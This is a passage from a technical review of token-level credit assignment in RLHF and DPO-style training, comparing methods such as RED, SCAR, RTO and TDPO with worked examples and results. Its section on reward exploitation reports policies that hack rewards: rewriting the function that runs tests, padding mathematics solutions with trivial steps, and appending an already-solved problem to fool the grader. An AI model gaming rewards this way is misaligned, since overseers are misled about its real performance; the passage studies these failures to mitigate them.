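Suppose the reward model scores the prompt alone at 0.5, then scores the text at 0.7, 1.9, 1.6 and 2.0 after each of the reply's four tokens. Each token's reward is the change in score, so the rewards are 0.2, 1.2, −0.3 and 0.4. The third token gets negative credit even though the full reply scores well. The rewards add up to 1.5, which is the final score minus the prompt's score. The prompt's score is the same for every reply, so subtracting it doesn't affect which reply is best.

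The return from any token is the final score minus the reward model's score for the text before that token. In the example, the returns are 1.5, 1.3, 0.1 and 0.4. The subtracted score doesn't depend on the token being chosen, so it acts as a baseline. At λ = 1, the average gradient is therefore the same as with the sparse reward.

RED would therefore also be useless with a perfect critic, which would learn to predict returns lowered by the score so far and so cancel the extra rewards in every advantage. RED can help only because real critics are poor. But reward models learn from finished replies, and Zhang points out that partial replies lie outside this training data. Yuan and colleagues traced the shrinking of PPO's replies to a critic that started out with reward-model scores for partial replies, and RED could introduce the same bias when λ is below 1.

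RED did well when Li and colleagues trained three models with PPO on Nectar, a question-answering dataset. The oldest model, LLaMA-7B, earned an average reward of 1.455 with the sparse reward, 3.475 with RED and −0.428 with ABC. LLaMA3-8B earned 3.965 with the sparse reward, 5.625 with RED and 2.482 with ABC, which was slightly below its starting point of 2.513. Li and colleagues suggest that attention misidentified the tokens behind the score and misled the policy. ABC's record against the sparse reward is therefore mixed. It clearly won on film reviews, won once and lost once in dialogue, and lost twice on Nectar.

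The team also tested how accurate the token rewards need to be. They added random noise to each one, up to the size of the normal variation within a reply, and adjusted the last reward to keep the total fixed. RED still beat the sparse reward. Precise attribution may therefore be unnecessary, although random noise averages out over many replies and a consistent mistake, such as always giving full stops too much reward, would not.

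### Removing or altering parts of the reply

SCAR, Cao and colleagues' method, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. SCAR treats pieces of the reply as players and scores versions of the reply with some of the pieces blanked out. A piece's credit is the average amount it adds to the score over every order in which the pieces could be added. Suppose piece A alone scores 1, piece B alone scores 0 and the two together score 2. A adds 1 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so it gets 1.5. B adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so it gets 0.5.

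With $N$ pieces there are $2^N$ versions to score, so Cao and colleagues group tokens into phrases or sentences and use an approximation whose compute grows with $N^2$. SCAR had the highest average reward on all three tasks in their comparison: 9.27 on film reviews, 4.35 on summaries and 7.31 in dialogue. AI judges preferred its output to the sparse-reward model's in 61.2% of summaries and 56.3% of dialogue answers. Like RED, SCAR depends on the reward model's scores for incomplete text. Like ABC, it bases an early piece's reward on text that comes later, so it can also give the last piece too little credit.

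Chen and colleagues designed S2T-RLHF to avoid unstable token-level credit. It first divides the score among sentences, deleting single words from a sentence and recording how the reward changes. A bargaining rule turns these changes into shares and is meant to keep important sentences from getting almost nothing. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. In training, the method multiplies the whole reply's advantage by a limited weight for each token, so late tokens don't lose credit just for being late, but every token's credit still has the same sign. GPT-4o-mini preferred S2T-RLHF's replies to ABC's by 51.5% to 38.0%, with the rest tied, and to SCAR's by about 48% to 43%. It also preferred them by 54.5% to 35.4% to replies from a version that divided the score only among sentences.

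### Reward exploitation when the total stays fixed

Finer credit might reduce reward exploitation. If an accurate answer ends with a pointless compliment, a single high score makes the compliment more likely along with the rest of the answer. Chen and colleagues argue that pushing all tokens in the same direction lets a few patterns that strongly influence the reward model dominate training, which raises the risk of reward hacking.

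Whether finer credit helps depends on how the reward model scores the compliment. If the compliment adds nothing to the score, accurate credit stops it from being reinforced along with the good answer. But exploitation arises when the reward model wrongly gives the compliment a high score, and accurate credit then identifies the compliment as the source of the score and reinforces it more strongly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that redistribution doesn't correct a reward model that is wrong.

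The same applies to rewards from automatic tests. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built a coding task that gives a reward of 3.0 for passing the tests, which a model can do by rewriting the function that runs them. As long as the total stays at 3.0, dividing the reward differently among the tokens doesn't change how much the model gets for this trick.

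Better credit assignment may also help a policy find such tricks sooner. Chan and colleagues concede that ABC could worsen overfitting to the reward model because it improves optimisation. They saw no more overfitting than with the sparse reward, but they didn't study the question fully. On film reviews, ABC matched the sparse reward's best result in fewer than half as many steps. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the policy trained with S2T-RLHF moved furthest from the reference model, followed by those trained with token-level credit, sentence-level credit and the single score. Their final rewards ranked in the same order.

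SCAR and ABC both get more reward for the same distance from the reference model, and Cao and colleagues argue that this shows SCAR's gains are genuine. But a policy that exploited the reward model efficiently would show the same pattern, because neither reward nor distance measures whether the replies are good. Preferences from a separate judge are better evidence, and ABC, SCAR and S2T-RLHF all did well on those.

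For RED, the judge's verdict depends on the model. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each trained model's Nectar answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning:

| Model | Reward, sparse | Reward, RED | GPT-4 wins minus losses, sparse | GPT-4 wins minus losses, RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 1.455 | 3.475 | +2.0 | +39.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 3.965 | 5.625 | +12.5 | +13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.155 | 4.504 | +6.5 | +5.0 |

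For LLaMA-7B, the higher reward came with much better answers. For LLaMA3-8B, the reward rose by 1.66 but GPT-4's judgment barely changed, and for Qwen2.5-7B the lead fell from 6.5 to 5.0 points. The percentages move in steps of half a point, which suggests only about 200 comparisons per model, so small differences are weak evidence. The results are consistent with mild reward exploitation, but also with a judge that can't detect small improvements.

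In a second RED experiment, LLaMA-7B was trained with RLOO to be both helpful and harmless. The reward was half the difference between the helpfulness and harm scores. Adding RED raised the helpfulness score from 1.326 to 2.270 and the harm score from 0.852 to 2.049, so the reward fell from about 0.24 to 0.11. The policy was therefore failing to optimise its reward rather than exploiting it. With PPO and the same combined reward, RED lowered the harm score from 0.674 to 0.406.

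### Rewards that change the total

Some dense rewards add new judgements instead of dividing an existing score, which creates new ways to cheat. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained a process reward model, which grades each step of a mathematics solution, and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. One of their rewards combined the share of correct steps with a verdict $y$ on the whole solution, which is 1 if the model accepts it and 0 if not:

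$$r = 0.4 \cdot \frac{\text{correct steps}}{\text{all steps}} + 0.6 \cdot y.$$

A rejected solution with two correct steps out of four gets a reward of 0.2. Adding 16 trivial correct steps makes 18 of 20 steps correct and raises the reward to 0.36, although the solution is still wrong. The policy learned to do this by splitting simple operations into many small steps. Training reward kept rising, but this design had the lowest test accuracy of the four. Scoring a solution by its worst step would remove this incentive, because extra correct steps can't raise the minimum score.

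Another design had the opposite effect. It gave each step +1 or −1 divided by the number of steps, subtracted the average step reward across all sampled solutions, and added up the results. The policy learned to put its whole solution into a single step. If the average step reward is 0.1, a correct one-step solution gets 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 before rescaling. Each step of a correct ten-step solution gets 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, so the total is also 0.

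A single verdict on the whole solution could also be exploited. Rahman and colleagues found that the policy learned to append an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The reward model graded that problem instead and gave full marks, while test accuracy fell almost to zero. They stopped this by giving no reward to solutions that had more than one final answer or any text after the final answer. With those rules in place, training on the verdict alone produced an average accuracy of 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on the known correct answers.

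## Learning token rewards from preference pairs

Dividing a score among tokens requires a reward model that has already produced the score. Another approach is to learn a reward for each token from people's comparisons. The difficulty is that people compare whole replies. If the token rewards $r(s_t, y_t)$ of a reply add up to its score, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

$$P(y^1 \succ y^2 \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t r(s_t^1, y_t^1) - \sum_t r(s_t^2, y_t^2)\Big),$$

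and only the totals matter. A four-token reply with a total of 2 could have rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 2, or 0.5 each, or 3, −1, 0 and 0. Potential-based shaping can turn one set of token rewards into endlessly many others that predict exactly the same preferences, so more comparisons don't remove the ambiguity.

One solution is to ask people for more detailed feedback. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had annotators mark the irrelevant or false parts of answers in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. Annotators rarely agreed on where an error began and ended, but they agreed fairly well on which sentences contained false statements. The resulting reward models therefore scored sentences and parts of sentences, not tokens. Marking errors took about six minutes per question, the same as comparing answers.

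In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues rewarded GPT-2 after each sentence for the change in an automatic toxicity score. These changes add up to the whole-text score plus a constant, so only the timing differed from the usual single reward at the end. Toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.081 with sentence rewards, but only to 0.130 with a single reward. This difference appeared even though the texts had at most 48 tokens.

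In *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2023), Yang, Zhang and colleagues learned token rewards from ordinary preference pairs. Any such method needs a way to choose among equivalent rewards, and Direct Preference Optimization provides one.

### Token rewards in a DPO-trained model

Rafael Rafailov and others introduced Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) in 2023 to train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model or PPO. It uses a known solution to the RLHF problem. The policy with the highest expected score after the KL penalty is

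$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the score gives $R(x,y) = \rho_{\pi^*}(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$, where $\rho_\pi(y)$ is the scaled log-ratio of a policy $\pi$, meaning $\beta$ times the logarithm of $\pi(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for every reply to a prompt, so it cancels when two replies are compared. DPO can therefore replace the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula with log-ratios and train the policy $\pi_\theta$ directly. For a preferred reply $y^w$ and a rejected reply $y^l$, the loss is

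$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(u), \qquad u = \rho_{\pi_\theta}(y^w) - \rho_{\pi_\theta}(y^l).$$

This derivation treats a reply as one action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derived the same loss from token-level decisions. Since the log-probability of a reply is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = R(x,y) - V^*(x), \qquad V^*(x) = \beta \log Z(x).$$

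The scaled log-ratios therefore add up to the total reward minus a constant set by the prompt. Each one is

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, y_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the highest expected future reward, after KL penalties, that any policy could get from state $s$. It is zero once the reply is finished. The log-ratio is therefore a token's advantage under the optimal policy, which usually differs from the token's raw reward.

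Suppose each reply has two tokens, A or B followed by C or D. The reference model gives each option a probability of one half, and $\beta = 1$. Only the reply AC receives a nonzero reward, a score of 2 at its last token.

| Reply | Score | First log-ratio | Second log-ratio | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 2 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 1.05 |
| AD | 0 | 0.48 | −1.43 | −0.95 |
| BC | 0 | −0.95 | 0 | −0.95 |
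| BD | 0 | −0.95 | 0 | −0.95 |

Each sum is the score minus 0.95. AD and BC both score 0, but the log-ratios correctly assign the negative values to D in AD and to B in BC. A has no raw reward, but its log-ratio is positive because the optimal policy follows it with C 88% of the time. Choosing A would be worth much less for a policy that rarely wrote C after it. The log-ratios can therefore differ from the advantages used in PPO, which depend on what the current policy would write next.

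DPO resolves the ambiguity because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to 1. If the totals are known for every possible reply, only one set of log-ratios fits. Real datasets contain only a few replies per prompt, so a trained model only estimates these advantages, and how it divides the total among tokens depends on how the network generalises. The DPO gradient gives every token in a reply the same weight, multiplying its log-probability gradient by $\beta\sigma(-u)$ in the preferred reply and by $-\beta\sigma(-u)$ in the rejected reply. Differences between tokens emerge only over many pairs, as they do with uniform credit in reinforcement learning.

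There is little direct evidence about how well this works. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a $38,000 job offer and introduced two errors, changing the offer to $250,000 and the "entry level position" to a "management position". The log-ratios of a DPO-trained model changed mainly at these two errors. They showed a handful of such examples and called for a larger study.

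They also found signs that a model's implicit reward can be exploited. Beam search keeps several of the most probable unfinished replies at each step, and with a DPO-trained model this amounts to searching for high reward. Five beams improved the win rate on summaries by 10–15%, but more beams made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate.

### Reinforced Token Optimization

Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), the method of Zhong and colleagues, uses these log-ratios as rewards for PPO. It first trains a DPO model, $\pi_{\text{dpo}}$, on the preference pairs. A new policy then starts from the reference model and receives

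$$r_t = \beta_1 \log \frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} - \beta_2 \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

at every token, plus $\beta_3 R$ at the last one, where $R$ comes from a small reward model. If the DPO model gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the reference model gives it 0.1, the first term is $0.05 \times \log 4$, or about 0.07, at the paper's setting of $\beta_1 = 0.05$.

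Without the final score, the best policy for this reward would be proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,(\pi_{\text{dpo}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})^{\beta_1/\beta_2}$. If $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ were equal, PPO would at best reproduce the DPO model. The paper sets $\beta_2 = 0.01$, which makes the exponent 5, so if DPO doubled the odds of one reply over another, the best policy for RTO's token rewards would multiply them by 32. Errors in the log-ratios could matter more when the policy is pushed this far beyond the DPO model. Zhong and colleagues say the final score helps prevent extremely long or short replies.

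They also argue for token rewards theoretically, by counting the replies a learner must try to find the best one. In their setup, replies have $H$ tokens from a vocabulary of $A$, and a token's reward is the log-probability that a strong model such as GPT-4 gives it. The best reply has a probability of at least $A^{-\xi}$ under that model. A learner that sees only total rewards needs $A^H$ tries, while one that sees token rewards needs at most $A^{\min(\xi+1,\,H)}$. Adding tokens cannot raise a reply's probability, so once an opening's probability falls below $A^{-\xi}$, the learner can rule out every reply that starts with it. For $A = 2$, $H = 3$ and $\xi = 1$, token rewards reduce the number of tries from eight to at most four.

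This result depends on unrealistic premises. If a strong model's token probabilities were available, one could use that model to write the reply. Ruling out openings also requires rewards that are never positive, but DPO log-ratios are often positive. In the proof, the learner with only total rewards must try every reply because, unlike a language model, it can't generalise from one reply to another. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and 100-token replies, there are $A^H \approx 10^{470}$ possible replies, yet ordinary RLHF improves models with far fewer.

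Zhong and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on the preference dataset UltraFeedback and measured its win rate against a fixed model's answers on two similar benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. The controlled win rates correct for the judge's preference for long answers on AlpacaEval 2 and its preference for certain styles on Arena-Hard.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard, controlled | Arena-Hard, raw |
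|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13.22 | 8.58 | 9.2 | 8.9 |
| DPO | 17.40 | 12.23 | 13.2 | 13.8 |
| SimPO | 25.46 | 20.20 | 14.5 | 15.2 |
| PPO | 19.47 | 12.89 | 16.2 | 15.6 |
| RTO | 27.00 | 22.45 | 20.3 | 21.4 |
| RS-PPO | 27.52 | 21.69 | 19.2 | 19.9 |
| RTO, paid per sentence | 23.77 | 19.17 | 19.0 | 19.7 |
| RTO, all paid at the end | 21.09 | 13.06 | 13.1 | 12.1 |

RTO beat PPO by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.1 on Arena-Hard in controlled win rates. It also matched PPO's AlpacaEval 2 performance with about an eighth of the data and kept improving with more, while PPO levelled off. But SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses average log-probabilities and no reference model, came within 1.6 points of RTO on AlpacaEval 2 without token-level credit. Large gains on AlpacaEval 2 therefore don't require better credit assignment, although RTO led SimPO more clearly on Arena-Hard.

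PPO may also have been a weak baseline in some of these experiments. On Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge, RTO beat PPO 67% of the time, but the model before RLHF also beat PPO, 59% of the time. Each comparison used 100 prompts.

### Separating timing from a better reward

RTO could be better than PPO because the DPO model adds useful information about reply quality, or because using it spreads the reward over the tokens. RS-PPO ("RS" for reward shaping) tests this by adding the DPO log-ratios as rewards at every token and subtracting their sum at the last token, so each reply's total reward is again just the reward model's score. The DPO model then affects only when the policy receives the reward. RS-PPO did about as well as RTO on AlpacaEval 2 and about one point worse on Arena-Hard, so most of RTO's advantage doesn't seem to come from the information the DPO model adds to the total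 reward.

Comparing RS-PPO with PPO is less straightforward. PPO used an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which also served as the starting point for its critic. RTO used a 1-billion-parameter model for both purposes, and the two methods had different learning rates. Zhong and colleagues didn't report a run that gave the smaller model's score only at the end of the reply, so the 8-point gap between RS-PPO and PPO on AlpacaEval 2 could partly reflect the differences in models and learning rates. The larger reward model should normally help PPO, but PPO's critic may have been worse.

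The two RTO variants avoid this problem because they keep RTO's total reward and change only which tokens receive it. Moving all the reward to the last token lowered the AlpacaEval 2 result from 27.00 to 21.09, and moving it to the end of each sentence lowered the result to 23.77. Together with RS-PPO, this is good evidence that earlier rewards help PPO on chat replies.

It is weaker evidence that the log-ratios identify the right tokens. RS-PPO's return from any token is the final score minus the log-ratios already given as reward for earlier tokens. As with RED, the average gradient at λ = 1 would therefore be the same as with a single reward at the end. The experiments used λ = 0.95, and at that value a late reward has little effect on the start of a long reply unless the critic predicts it. Splitting the score evenly across tokens would also have delivered reward earlier, but Zhong and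 colleagues didn't test that, so their results don't separate the benefit of earlier reward from the benefit of better attribution.

### Token-level DPO

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, changed the DPO loss instead of using DPO to supply rewards. They observed that during DPO training, the policy moves away from the reference model faster on rejected replies than on preferred ones. Their method, TDPO, measures this drift with the sequential KL divergence, which compares the full next-token distributions at each position and adds up the differences:

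$$D(x,y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\big).$$

This divergence is large when the policy gives little probability to tokens that the reference model considers likely, so limiting it helps to preserve variety. The first version of TDPO subtracts the difference in drift from the DPO margin $u$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{1} = -\log\sigma(u - \delta), \qquad \delta = \beta D(x,y^l) - \beta D(x,y^w).$$

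Suppose $u = 2$, $\beta = 0.1$, and the drift is 12 on the rejected reply and 5 on the preferred one. Then $\delta = 0.7$, the margin falls to 1.3, and the loss rises from 0.13 to 0.24. Training can reduce the loss by limiting drift on the rejected reply, but also by increasing drift on the preferred one. The second version prevents the latter:

$$\mathcal{L}_{2} = -\log\sigma(u - \alpha\,\delta_2), \qquad \delta_2 = \beta D(x,y^l) - \mathrm{sg}\big(\beta D(x,y^w)\big).$$

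The stop-gradient operator, sg, keeps the preferred reply's drift in the loss but treats it as a constant when computing the gradient, so training can't lower the loss just by increasing that drift. The weight $\alpha$, usually 0.5, controls the strength of the whole correction.

Zeng and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. DPO reached 59.43% accuracy against the human-chosen replies and an entropy of 3.196, a measure of how varied the model's replies are. The first version raised entropy to 4.727 but accuracy only to 60.08%. The second version raised entropy to 4.915 and accuracy to 67.33%.

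TDPO is "token-level" in that it controls divergence at each position. Its preference labels still apply to whole replies, and nothing in the loss identifies which token made a person prefer one reply over the other. The DPO part of its gradient gives every token in a reply the same weight.

Later comparisons of TDPO with DPO gave mixed results. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, TDPO scored 20.13 against DPO's 17.40 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, but 11.97 against 12.23 on the raw version. The two tied at 13.2 on style-controlled Arena-Hard, and TDPO was 1.5 points behind on the raw version. In *2D-DPO*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) found that TDPO scored lower than DPO on Arena-Hard with both models they tested, by 3.5 and 2.5 points. On length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, TDPO was 0.7 points ahead with one model and 3.1 behind with the other.

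2D-DPO uses GPT-4 to score each sentence for five qualities, including correctness and clarity, which adds information that whole-reply labels lack. Even so, it beat ordinary DPO by only 0.4 to 2.4 points on these measures.

### Giving tokens unequal weight

Two methods from 2026 go further than TDPO by weighting some tokens more heavily than others in the loss. Both calculate the weights from the log-ratios of the model being trained, so they need no new labels.

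*Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) multiplies each token's log-ratio by a credit $c_t$ before adding them up. A small network sets the credits, which average 1 within each reply, using the size of the log-ratio and the reference model's entropy, or uncertainty about the next token. The credits are meant to reduce noise in the total by giving more weight to tokens with a strong signal and less to tokens with a noisy one. Entropy helps identify noisy tokens because log-ratios vary more during training where the reference model is uncertain.

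The credits also change during training. In one run, only 33.6% of the tokens in the top fifth early in training were still in it at the end. Keeping the early credits fixed improved little on DPO, while updating them throughout training helped much more. With Llama-3-8B and two automatic sources of preference labels, Se-DPO raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 from 40.8% to 50.6% and from 41.7% to 47.2%. On Arena-Hard, they rose from 36.2% to 43.3% and from 30.4% to 42.6%.

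But on MT-Bench, where a model gives answers to multi-turn questions a grade out of 10, Se-DPO scored 6.9 and 7.4. DPO scored 8.2 and 8.0, and the model before preference training scored 7.9. Zhao and colleagues do not explain this drop. They also cite earlier work that found large implicit rewards on punctuation and line breaks, though they attribute such noise to the early stages of training.

*TLRS-DPO* (Ji and Wan, 2026) scores tokens only in rejected replies. It assigns a risk to each token that the policy makes more likely than the reference model does. Tokens whose risk is far above the reply's median incur an extra penalty, which grows during training. TLRS-DPO's win rate was 73.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 62.8% for DPO, and 64.1% on Arena-Hard, compared with 51.2%. It took about 5% more computing time. When the researchers reversed 20% of the preference labels, TLRS-DPO's win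 rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell by 2.9 points and DPO's by 8.7.

Finding risky tokens accounts for only part of the gain. On a subset of grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy was 72.4% with DPO, 75.1% with TLRS-DPO without token scoring, and 80.7% with the full method. The selection rule can also fail to separate risky tokens from the rest. In one version, tokens that the policy has made less likely get a risk of zero. If they make up more than half of a reply, the median risk and the threshold are both zero, so every token passes and the penalty becomes an average over the whole reply.

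TLRS-DPO also interprets log-ratios differently from RTO. RTO treats a high log-ratio as a sign that a token is good and rewards it in either reply, whereas TLRS-DPO treats a high log-ratio in a rejected reply as a likely mistake. If a rejected reply contains one accurate sentence and a serious error elsewhere, RTO could correctly reward the accurate sentence while TLRS-DPO penalises it. But if the policy has wrongly learned to favour the error, RTO would reinforce the error while TLRS-DPO would help to correct it. The preference label doesn't distinguish these cases because it records only that a person rejected the reply.
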